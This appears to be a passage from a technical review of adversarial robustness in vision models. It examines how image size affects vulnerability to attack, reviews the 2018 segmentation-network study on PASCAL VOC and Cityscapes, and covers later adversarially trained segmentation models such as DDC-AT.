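A 500×375 VOC photograph has 562,500 colour values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. At initialisation, the increase in loss from a given ε should grow with the square root of that number, which is 750 for the photograph and about 55 for the CIFAR-10 image. The same ε should therefore raise the loss about 13.5 times as much on the photograph, and a change of 0.6/255 there should raise it as much as 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 image.

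The same result holds for deep networks, whether fully connected or convolutional. The gradient for one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A ReLU unit blocks about half of its incoming signals, and the usual initialisation compensates by doubling the variance of the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the number of paths and the size of the weights then cancel exactly, layer by layer, so the average squared gradient per input value is 1/d regardless of the network's depth or layer width.

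However, the proof applies only to networks with random weights, before training, and does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. It also concerns the loss, not the number of errors. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the loss but no classifications, so a 13.5-fold rise in damage need not mean 13.5 times as many errors.

### Enlarged CIFAR-10 images

To find out whether the effect persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at every size, and spaced out the filters on larger images so that each still covered about the same part of the picture. They attacked the networks using PGD with a very small budget of 0.08% of the colour range, or about 0.2/255.

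After ordinary training, ‖g‖₁ still grew linearly with √d, and the networks for larger images were more vulnerable. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes.

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels does not have to make a network more vulnerable. The network could first average each block of copied pixels, which would recover the original 32×32 image. If the attacker can change each copy by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε, so the extra pixels would not help the attacker. Ordinary training evidently does not produce networks that do this.

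As the researchers increased the perturbation used in PGD training, vulnerability depended less on image size, until the dependence disappeared. Clean accuracy barely fell until around the point where the dependence was nearly gone. For adversarially trained networks, the tradeoff between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every size, as though each network shrank the image back to 32 pixels before classifying it.

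The researchers also found that gradients on training images stopped depending on image size after about 50 passes through the data, even without adversarial training. On test images, the gradients still grew with √d. Training may remove the initial sensitivity only near the training images, leaving the network close to its random starting state elsewhere.

Under the same theory, average pooling, which replaces a block of values with its mean, should reduce the gradients. In a test on ordinary CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that reduced the image in other ways, but by less than the theory predicted.

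### Shrinking real photographs

Copying pixels enlarges an image without adding the information that the extra pixels of a real photograph carry. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broad ones, collected about 80,000 photographs of 256×256 pixels, and repeated the experiment with the photographs shrunk to different sizes. Vulnerability again rose with image size, but this time PGD training achieved a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

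Shrinking every photograph to give the attacker fewer pixels would therefore have worked less well than keeping the full size and training adversarially. The added detail seems to have helped the classifier more than the added pixels helped the attacker. However, the attacks in this experiment used small perturbations, and the result could differ at 8/255.

### 192 networks at four image sizes

The largest experiment of this kind dates from June 2026. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank three collections of large images to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side:

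- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the classifier has to tell which generator made each one.

The experiments used four network designs. Three were convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50). The fourth added a small trainable classifier to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web images. Each design had four versions: one without a defence, one with JPEG compression of the input, one with a denoiser and one with adversarial training. With four image sizes and three datasets, this made 192 networks.

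The researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that made each network misclassify each image, rather than fixing a budget and counting mistakes. They measured perturbation size as mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Their summary measure, MSE90, is the smallest MSE that is enough to make a network misclassify at least 90% of the images it had classified correctly. A lower MSE90 means a less robust network.

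The square root of the MSE gives a typical change per colour value. For example, an MSE90 of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to 0.0037 of the range, or 0.94 steps out of 255. The table converts the published values this way.

| Dataset and network | Training | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 4.53 | 3.11 | 2.37 | 1.92 |
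| Food-30, CLIP | ordinary | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Food-30, CLIP | adversarial | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 1.83 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

In every row, the change needed to fool a network got smaller as the images got larger. On VegSeed, it took a change of 6.6 steps to fool the most robust network at 64 pixels and 1.7 steps to fool the most robust one at 400 pixels. Adversarial training made every network on Food-30 and ResynthDB harder to fool at every size, but it did not remove the decline, although it had done so on enlarged CIFAR-10.

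The decline did not follow the √d rule closely. Between 64 and 400 pixels, √d grows by a factor of 6.25, so the required change should shrink by the same factor. For ResNet-50 with ordinary training, it shrank by a factor of 2.8 on Food-30 and 11 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when a classifier depends on weak cues, such as the faint traces that distinguish one image generator from another. Shrinking an image probably erases some of those traces, which would force the network to use coarser features that are harder to alter.

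The paper reports that MSE90 on ResynthDB fell by a factor of more than 20, but this figure compares the most robust network at each image size, which was not always the same one. For individual adversarially trained designs, MSE90 fell by factors ranging from 23 for EfficientNet to about 340 for MobileNet.

The number of inputs does not easily explain the CLIP results. CLIP resizes every image to 224×224 pixels, so the network always receives 150,528 values, whether the dataset's images are 64 or 400 pixels wide. The required change still fell, so the amount of detail in the picture, or the resizing itself, must account for at least part of the drop.

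Whether larger images are easier to attack also depends on how the perturbation is measured. MSE is an average over colour values, and a larger image has more of them, so the perturbation's total Euclidean length can grow even when MSE falls. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the total length rose from about 2.0 at 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400, which by itself would suggest that larger images are harder to attack. A limit per colour value, such as the usual ε, is probably fairer for comparing sizes, because a change of two steps per value is about equally faint on a small image and a large one.

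Many of the changes in the table are smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the altered picture would probably undo some of the attacks. This matters most for the networks with ordinary training, which were easy to fool anyway.

MSE90 also leaves out images that the network misclassified before any attack, and the networks for small images usually made more of those mistakes. At very small perturbations, a network for large images could therefore have a higher robust score despite its lower MSE90.

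The researchers repeated the attacks with a chosen wrong class as the target. On Food-30, these targeted attacks needed on average 3.6 times the MSE of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. The ratio also fell on VegSeed, from 3.8 to 2.3, but on ResynthDB it fell and then rose, ending at 3.9.

### A theorem about high-dimensional space

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examines whether every classifier must have adversarial examples once images have enough pixels. It treats an image with n colour values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which a classifier divides into regions, one per class. When n is large, almost every point of the cube lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. If a class has at most half of the cube, the other classes together fill at least half, so most points of the class are a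 short distance from a wrong answer.

Let r be the Euclidean distance that the attacker may move the image, and let U be the highest probability density of the class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance r, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πr²) / (2πr)

(The exponent here includes a correction that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made to the published statement.)

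With U = 1 and r = 1, the probability is over 99%. The formula does not include the number of pixels, but that number determines how visible a distance of 1 is. Spreading this distance evenly over an image changes each colour value by 4.6 steps out of 255 in CIFAR-10, but by only a third of a step in a 500×375 photograph.

The theorem is much weaker for the usual budget, which limits the largest change to any one value rather than the total distance. For example, a classifier might only check whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey. Changing that pixel by half its range always fools the classifier, and in a large image this is a tiny Euclidean perturbation. But a limit of 8/255 per value would protect the classifier on most images drawn uniformly at random, however many pixels they had.

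The guarantee also depends on U. A class with U = 1 would consist almost entirely of random static. Photographs of a cat occupy a far smaller part of the cube, so their U is much higher. If U grows quickly as images get larger, the guarantee disappears. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this. They gave the example of MNIST digits enlarged by copying pixels, where size has no fundamental link to robustness, and argued that the data distribution, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

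Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box that contains its images and is aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more concentrated class. On Food-30, the average λ rose from 0.82 for 32×32 images to 2.27 for 96×96 images. In the other two datasets, λ also rose with image size.

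Even the lowest of these values makes the theorem useless. With λ = 0.82 and n = 3,072, the box fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁴ of the cube, so U must be at least 10¹⁰⁹⁴. The formula then guarantees an adversarial example only if the attacker may change a typical colour value by about half its range, which would destroy the picture.

The volume estimates are rough because the method needs more images than there are colour values, and the datasets have only a few hundred to a few thousand images per class. The researchers made at least 30,000 images for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of all possible images. But errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain why the theorem doesn't apply to perturbations as faint as those in their attacks, because λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for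 it to apply.

Photographs therefore violate the assumption that would make adversarial examples inevitable, yet networks still get easier to attack as photographs get larger. Violating that assumption does not prove that a robust classifier exists. Pal and co-workers showed that a robust classifier requires concentrated classes, but the classes must also lie far enough apart, which is hard to measure for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks. The cause is clearer for enlarged CIFAR-10, because averaging the copied pixels would remove the attacker's advantage and ordinary networks fail to do this.

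### Pixel count and intrinsic dimension

The averaging example suggests that the harm comes from pixels the classifier does not need. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) made this idea precise in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* using intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the images in a dataset vary. A video of a door opening may have a million pixels per frame, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle of the door determines the whole picture. Three methods gave estimates of 13 to 38 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values.

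If the training images never vary in a certain direction, the network's weights in that direction act like a constant added to the output for every training image, so ordinary training does not remove them. An attacker can then change the network's answer by moving an image in that direction. People still see the same object, because the change is unrelated to how real images differ.

Haldar and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained to convergence on data that form well-separated clusters. As the gap between the number of inputs and the data's intrinsic dimension grows, the largest change the attacker must make to any single input shrinks towards zero. The Euclidean length of the perturbation also shrinks, but levels off at a constant.

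One experiment tested the prediction by adding a plain grey border to MNIST digits. The border contains no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged, but networks became easier to fool as the border got wider. The same happened with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The number of colour values per image grew 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed at 12 and the other two rose by less than 10%. The networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to PGD with budgets of up to 16/255.

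In a simulation with the number of inputs fixed at 2,000, raising the intrinsic dimension of the data made the networks more robust. So networks trained on two datasets with equally large images may not be equally robust. A VOC street scene with people, cars and bicycles can vary in more ways than a centred picture of one dog, so VOC's extra pixels may reduce robustness less than one would expect from image size alone.

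All these networks had ordinary training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps because it adds variation in every direction, including those in which clean images never vary, so training must also adjust the network's weights in those directions. This would explain why strong PGD training removed the size effect on enlarged CIFAR-10 and why such training needs so much data.

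### When larger images were more robust

In several experiments, robustness did not always fall as images grew. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house-number images and attacked undefended networks. Under most attacks, robustness first rose with image size and then fell. The networks also lost clean accuracy at the smallest sizes, and the researchers suspected overfitting. The initial rise disappeared under Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack.

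Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested images at half, normal and double size on four small-image datasets, and at quarter, half and full size on ImageNet. Without a defence, the smallest MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were nearly always the most robust. On CIFAR-100, the original 32-pixel images did best under every attack. Shrinking them to 16 pixels removed features that the classifier needed, and enlarging them to 64 gave the attacker more pixels to change. On ImageNet, the attacks reduced every undefended network's accuracy to 3.1% or less, which was too low to show a trend with size.

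The pattern often reversed when Pan and Zufelt compressed or smoothed each image before classification. Larger images usually did better at small budgets, because compression could remove much of the perturbation and still leave enough detail to recognise the object. But on 14×14 MNIST digits, one smoothing method did more damage than the attack at budgets up to 8/255. The advantage of larger images often disappeared at large budgets. With JPEG compression, full-size ImageNet photographs did very poorly at 8/255 and 16/255, but with the smoothing method they remained the most robust at every budget.

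These results are better evidence about compression than about real robustness. Pan and Zufelt do not describe any adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the compression step into account, and such an attack might have erased the advantage of large images. Their CIFAR-10 networks for resized images also failed to learn properly unless they started from weights trained at 32 pixels, so the original size may have had an unfair advantage.

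Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers provide better evidence. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks on 224×224-pixel images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then tested them on larger versions of the test images. The robust score rose, which they call surprising because the same budget allows a stronger attack on a larger image. The attacker can enlarge any perturbation that works at 224 pixels and can also use finer patterns.

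Part of the gain may come from the scale of the objects. ImageNet training usually uses enlarged random crops, so objects look bigger in training than in testing, and a larger test image brings them closer to the size the network has learned. Even so, the result agrees with the 12-class ImageNet experiment. After adversarial training, extra detail can help a network more than the extra freedom it gives the attacker hurts it.

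Singh and colleagues also found large differences between networks at a single image size. They replaced the first layer of one network, which cut the image into separate 16×16 patches, with a short stack of ordinary convolutions. At 224 pixels, with the same training, this change raised the robust score from 20.8% to 40.0% under attacks limited by Euclidean distance, but only from 31.7% to 33.5% at 4/255. The √d calculation gives the same answer for almost any architecture at initialisation, but after adversarial training the way a network takes in its pixels can matter a great deal.

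## The 2018 test of segmentation networks on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes

The experiments on image size all used classifiers. Two early studies of segmentation networks showed that a single perturbation can make a network mislabel thousands of pixels in VOC images. Both studies differ from CIFAR-10 tests in image size, content, task and metric all at once. One also used Cityscapes, so its results on the two datasets can be compared with the same task and metric, although the images and classes differ.

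### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, were the first to attack segmentation and detection networks on VOC. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats every pixel as a separate classification problem. For each image, the attacker draws a random rule that replaces every class with a different one, so that all dog pixels, for example, get the target "train". The attacker then changes the image x to lower

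L = Σₙ [ f(x, n, lₙ) − f(x, n, l′ₙ) ]

where f(x, n, c) is the network's logit for class c at pixel n, lₙ is the pixel's true class and l′ₙ is the wrong class assigned to it. Lowering L reduces the score of the true class and raises the score of the wrong one.

At each step, DAG finds the pixels that the network still labels correctly and adds up the gradients for those pixels only. It scales the sum so that no colour value changes by more than 0.5 out of 255, and applies it to the image. The attack ends when the network labels no pixel correctly or after 200 steps.

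Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SegPGD* that pixels that are already misclassified have the largest losses, so they dominate the gradient of an ordinary attack even though raising their loss further gains the attacker nothing. This is a good reason for an attack to ignore them, but if it ignores them completely, some become correct again.

DAG has no perturbation budget, so the total change is the sum of its steps, but this was small in practice. Attacking a fully convolutional network (FCN, an early segmentation design) with a VGG backbone took 54 steps on average, and the typical change was less than one intensity level out of 255. On 736 VOC validation images, the attack reduced the network's mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, the mIoU returned to 65.5%, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise, not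 the amount.

The attack left background pixels alone for simplicity. Background is one of 21 classes, so a network that labelled it perfectly and missed every object would score 4.8%. The remaining 4.1% may therefore come almost entirely from background.

The perturbations transferred poorly between backbones. Those computed on the VGG-based FCN lowered the score of another VGG-based network from 70.7% to 45.2%, but lowered that of a ResNet-based network only from 76.1% to 74.0%.

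Xie and colleagues reported that DAG failed to converge within the step limit on fewer than 1% of images. According to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), however, DAG rarely gets every pixel misclassified on a dataset like Cityscapes, even after hundreds of steps, and the released code stops once 99% of pixels are misclassified.

### Eight network designs and four attacks

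In their 2018 conference paper, Arnab and colleagues objected that earlier robustness comparisons relied on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and covered only standard classifiers. Segmentation networks, they argued, add components whose effect on robustness nobody had studied in depth. They also cited the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as a defence that worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Saying it did not work on CIFAR-10 is harsh, given its robust score of 45.8% there, but the example supports their case for testing on several datasets.

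Arnab and colleagues tested eight designs, some with both a VGG and a ResNet backbone. VGG is a plain chain of layers, and ResNet adds residual connections that skip layers. All the networks had ordinary training. The public VOC versions of Deeplab v2 and PSPNet had been trained on the validation images, so the researchers retrained both without those images.

Removing overlaps leaves 346 VOC validation images, which is a small set for a score averaged over 21 classes. With about 1.5 object classes per image, each object class appears in roughly 26 images, so small differences between networks mean little. More recent work such as *SegTrans* (2025), which studies attacks that transfer between segmentation networks, uses all 1,449 validation images.

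The four attacks were FGSM and its iterative form, each in an untargeted and a targeted version. The targeted versions pushed the prediction at every pixel towards the network's least likely class for that pixel. The eight perturbation budgets ran from 0.25 to 32 out of 255. At 0.25, rounding to whole colour values would usually restore the original image, yet FGSM still reduced the VOC networks' mIoU by between 9% and 25% of its clean value.

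The main score is the IoU ratio, the share of its clean mIoU that a network keeps under attack. It allows for differences in clean accuracy but can make a poor network look good. Under FGSM at ε = 8, SegNet kept 22.6% of its clean mIoU and the VGG version of Deeplab v2 kept 20.8%, but SegNet's absolute mIoU was lower, at 9.7% against 13.9%. The table therefore gives the absolute mIoU on VOC, in per cent, at ε = 8.

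| Network | Backbone | Parameters | Clean | FGSM | Iterative | Iterative, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | VGG | 112 MB | 43.0 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Deeplab v2 | VGG | 145 MB | 66.9 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| FCN8s | VGG | 513 MB | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN8s | ResNet | 163 MB | 68.8 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Dilated-Net | VGG | 538 MB | 70.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Deeplab v2 | ResNet | 168 MB | 73.3 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
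| Deeplab v2, multiscale | ResNet | 168 MB | 73.9 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet | ResNet | 273 MB | 75.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |

### Accuracy, parameter count and robustness

PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images, but it had the highest score under attack in only 2 of the 32 combinations of attack and budget. Under the untargeted iterative attack at ε = 8, it did worse than the much less accurate VGG version of FCN8s. Across the group, more accurate networks still tended to be more robust. Arnab and colleagues called the multiscale version of Deeplab v2 the most robust and recommended it for safety-critical uses.

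The segmentation networks didn't follow the pattern Mądry and colleagues had found on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks with few parameters were the most vulnerable. On Cityscapes, E-Net, a 1.5 MB network for small devices, kept 9.6% of its clean mIoU under the targeted iterative attack at ε = 8. Dilated-Net, which has 341 times as many parameters, kept 7.7%. Dilated-Net was clearly more robust only under one-step attacks with ε of 4 or more. At ε = 8, it kept 21% under FGSM, compared with 11% for E-Net.

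The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Mądry and colleagues widened the layers of a single design, whereas E-Net and Dilated-Net differ in almost every way, including E-Net's heavy use of residual connections. FCN8s gives a fairer comparison, because its two versions score nearly the same on unperturbed images. The ResNet version has a third as many parameters as the other but did better under all three attacks in the table. Arnab and colleagues concluded that residual connections help but could not explain why.

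### One-step attacks on VOC and Cityscapes

FGSM at ε = 32 left PSPNet with 27.9% of its clean mIoU on VOC but only 2.5% on Cityscapes. The next table shows PSPNet's IoU ratio under the untargeted attacks at a range of budgets.

| Dataset and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, FGSM | 52% | 45% | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| Cityscapes, FGSM | 62% | 49% | 22% | 4% | 3% |
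| VOC, iterative | 41% | 22% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Cityscapes, iterative | 34% | 22% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Results on the two datasets differ greatly only under FGSM at large perturbation budgets. At ε = 2 and ε = 4, FGSM did somewhat less damage on Cityscapes than on VOC. Perturbations become noticeable on a screen at about ε = 8, so most of the difference occurs when they are visible. The iterative attack had about the same effect on both datasets.

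FGSM also beat the iterative attack on Cityscapes at ε = 16 and above, which should not happen, since an iterative attacker can search many more perturbations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this as a sign that the iterative attack is stuck. The step rule probably contributed. At ε = 32 it allows 36 steps of size 1, so a colour value reaches the limit only if at least 34 steps move it in the same direction, whereas FGSM moves every value by the full 32.

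This does not explain why FGSM was so much weaker on VOC, where the same iterative attack beat it easily. Arnab and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Cityscapes scenes vary less, and the dataset also labels regions such as road and sky. Image size could also be a cause, because the Cityscapes images had 2.8 times as many pixels as a typical VOC photograph, even at half their original height and width. The two PSPNets were also trained differently. The Cityscapes one was the public model, while Arnab and colleagues had trained the VOC one themselves on a single graphics processor.

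Stronger iterative attacks mostly remove the contrast at ε = 8. Gu and colleagues attacked ordinary PSPNets with 100 PGD steps and reduced the mIoU to 3.4% on VOC and 0.3% on Cityscapes. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity ran ten attacks on every image, kept the most damaging result and got 0.00% on both datasets (*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, 2024).

### Multiscale processing

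The multiscale version of Deeplab v2 processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights. It keeps the most confident of the three predictions at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations for each scale separately and for the combined network, then tested all of them on every version. The table gives the IoU ratio on VOC for the targeted iterative attack at ε = 8.

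| Version attacked | Computed at 50% | Computed at 75% | Computed at 100% | Computed on all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% scale | 18.0% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| 75% scale | 99.5% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 20.4% |
| 100% scale | 100.0% | 79.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| All scales | 99.6% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 21.5% |

A perturbation computed at half size had no effect at full size, even though the weights were identical. Convolutional networks respond differently to the same picture at different scales, and resizing destroys a finely tuned pattern. The combined network therefore kept over 90% of its score under any perturbation made for one scale. When the attacker included all three scales, it kept 21.5% of its score, only six points more than the full-size version kept under an attack made for that size.

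FCN8s showed the same pattern when Arnab and colleagues combined the scales only at test time, so the effect does not depend on multiscale training.

Poor transfer between scales is not a dependable defence either. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, resized the image at random in every attack step. On VOC, perturbations computed on a PSPNet lowered an FCN8s network's score from 69.1% to 44.2% without random resizing, and to 20.0% with it.

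### Random image transformations

If resizing disrupts a perturbation, other changes to the image might do so as well. Arnab and colleagues tried four of them on the multiscale Deeplab v2, each with a random strength:

- JPEG compression at a quality between 50% and 100%
- Gaussian blur with a bandwidth between 0 and 2
- colour jitter, which shifts each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness by up to 30
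- conversion to greyscale with random weights for red, green and blue

None of these changed the mIoU on clean images by more than about 2%. Under the targeted iterative attack, all four seemed to protect the network. But the attacker had computed those perturbations as though the transformation were absent, so Arnab and colleagues built an adaptive attack using expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had introduced this method to make perturbations that still work when the camera angle or viewpoint changes. The attacker cannot know which random transformation the network will apply, so each step follows the average gradient over many possible ones:

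xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ − α · sign( E_τ[ ∇ₓ L(f(τ(xₜ); θ), y_LL) ] ) )

Here τ is a random transformation, E_τ is the average over such transformations, and y_LL is the least likely class at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues estimated the average from ten random samples per step. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no usable gradient, like Pixel Deflection. When calculating the gradient, they treated JPEG compression as leaving the image unchanged.

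| Transformation | mIoU, attack ignores it | mIoU, attack averages over it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour jitter | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Random greyscale | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Nearly all the protection disappeared. Athalye and colleagues used similar methods to break two transformation defences for ImageNet classifiers, so the result is not specific to segmentation.

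The results for blur and colour jitter suggest that any transformation that affects the network's inner activations can disrupt a perturbation made without accounting for it. This is a simpler explanation for the apparent benefit of JPEG than the earlier one, that compression moves an altered image back towards natural images.

Keeping the choice of transformation secret may not protect a network, because an attacker who doesn't know it can start with perturbations made for greyscale. These transferred well, and the network scored at most 24.4% whichever transformation it used. Perturbations made for JPEG compression transferred badly to a network that used greyscale, which scored 50.0%.

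### Conditional random fields

Some segmentation networks end with a conditional random field (CRF), which makes nearby or similarly coloured pixels more likely to get the same label. Because adversarial perturbations look like fine noise, one might expect this smoothing to remove their effects. CRF-RNN, which adds a CRF to FCN8s as its last layers, resisted untargeted attacks better than FCN8s alone.

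Higher robustness was associated with higher confidence. The average probability of the chosen class was 99.1% in CRF-RNN and 95.2% in FCN8s. When a network labels a pixel correctly with very high confidence, that pixel has almost no loss and contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so it gives an untargeted attack little information. Smoothing does not explain the higher robustness, because stronger smoothing did not increase it.

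Two other attacks avoided this problem. FGSM perturbations computed on FCN8s without the CRF did more damage to CRF-RNN than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. Targeted attacks also removed the advantage, because the loss for the least likely class is large when the network is confident in another class.

### How the results hold up under stronger attacks

Arnab and colleagues set the number of attack steps with a rule from work on ImageNet classifiers, min(ε + 4, ⌈1.25ε⌉). This gives ten steps at ε = 8, while later segmentation studies used hundreds. Athalye and colleagues were already using 100 to 10,000 steps on classifiers in 2018, and *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) found that a large number of steps is essential for segmentation.

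The rule works worst at small budgets. At ε = 0.25 and 0.5 it gives a single step, so the iterative scores are identical to the one-step scores. At ε = 1 it gives two steps of size 1, and if the gradient for a colour value changes sign after the first step, the second step undoes the first. The untargeted iterative attack was weaker than FGSM at this budget on eight of the nine VOC networks in the published tables.

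The attacks also show signs of weakness at ε = 8, where perturbations computed for a different system twice did more damage to a network than those computed for the network itself. The attack on the full-size Deeplab v2 left 15.5% of its clean score. Perturbations computed on a network combining three scales left it with 9.6% when Arnab and colleagues averaged the scales' predictions instead of keeping the most confident. In the transformation experiment, perturbations made for JPEG compression reduced the network without any transformation to 11.6%, while the attack made for that network left 15.5%.

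Besides the number of steps, their small size probably limited the 2018 attacks. *SegPGD* reports a ten-step attack at ε = 8, with a random start and a step size of about 2.5 instead of 1. This attack reduced a Cityscapes PSPNet to 1.0%, whereas the iterative attacks of Arnab and colleagues left theirs at 8.9% and 16.9%. The comparison is rough because the networks had different backbones, but the larger steps probably account for much of the gap.

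A stronger attack can only lower a robust score, so the negative findings still hold. Large photographs, a harder task and hundreds of megabytes of parameters did not protect ordinary networks. Random transformations and CRFs looked like defences mainly because the attacks were not designed to account for them.

The rankings are much less secure. Even within the study, the order depended on the attack. The multiscale Deeplab v2 was the most robust network under FGSM at ε = 8, but the ResNet version of FCN8s did better than it under both targeted attacks. The ordinary networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested, including PSPNet and Deeplab v2's successor DeepLabv3, all fell to 0.00% mIoU at ε = 8. The advantages of ResNet over VGG, of multiscale over single-scale processing and of Deeplab v2 over PSPNet may therefore show only which networks were harder to attack in ten small steps. Some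 of these differences could be real at ε well below 8, where a strong attack might leave some networks above zero.

The recommendation to prefer Deeplab v2 for safety-critical uses is no longer well supported. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the defence that worked best on CIFAR-10 would also work on VOC.

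## Robust segmentation models of 2021 and 2022, and the attacks that defeated them

After the 2018 study, two groups applied adversarial training to segmentation, and each reported networks that kept between a quarter and almost half of their clean mIoU on VOC under attack. Stronger attacks later reduced the mIoU of the first group's network to zero. The second group did not release its weights, so outsiders could not run those attacks on its networks.

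This evidence concerns the task and the metric, and it does not isolate the effect of image size or content. The metric matters because the perturbation that lowers pixel accuracy the most is often not the one that lowers mIoU the most.

### DDC-AT

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) began with a plain form of adversarial training. A three-step attack altered half of the images in each training batch, and the rest stayed clean to protect the model's score on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had mixed their ImageNet batches in the same way. The attack's budget was 0.03 of the colour range (about 8/255) and each step was 0.01, so three steps were just enough to reach the limit.

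Their main proposal, DDC-AT, starts from the observation that an attack changes the predicted class of some pixels and not of others. Xu and colleagues argued that a sensitive clean pixel and its altered version are too different for one set of output layers to learn both at once. They therefore trained three branches on top of a shared backbone:

- The main branch learns from all pixels of the adversarial images, and from clean pixels whose predicted class survives the attack.
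- The auxiliary branch learns from clean pixels whose predicted class the attack changes.
- The mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels belong in which of the other two.

As training goes on, fewer clean pixels are sensitive, and the main branch takes over nearly all of them. The other two branches are then thrown away, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

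The table gives the published mIoU of a PSPNet on VOC, in per cent, under an iterative attack with different numbers of steps.

| Training | Clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Half adversarial | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |

Two steps of 0.01 reach at most 0.02 of the 0.03 budget, so the 75.6% is a score at about 5/255. DDC-AT's 5.9-point lead over the plain method at six steps is also uncertain, because the standard deviations are 4.0 and 3.2, from two training runs each.

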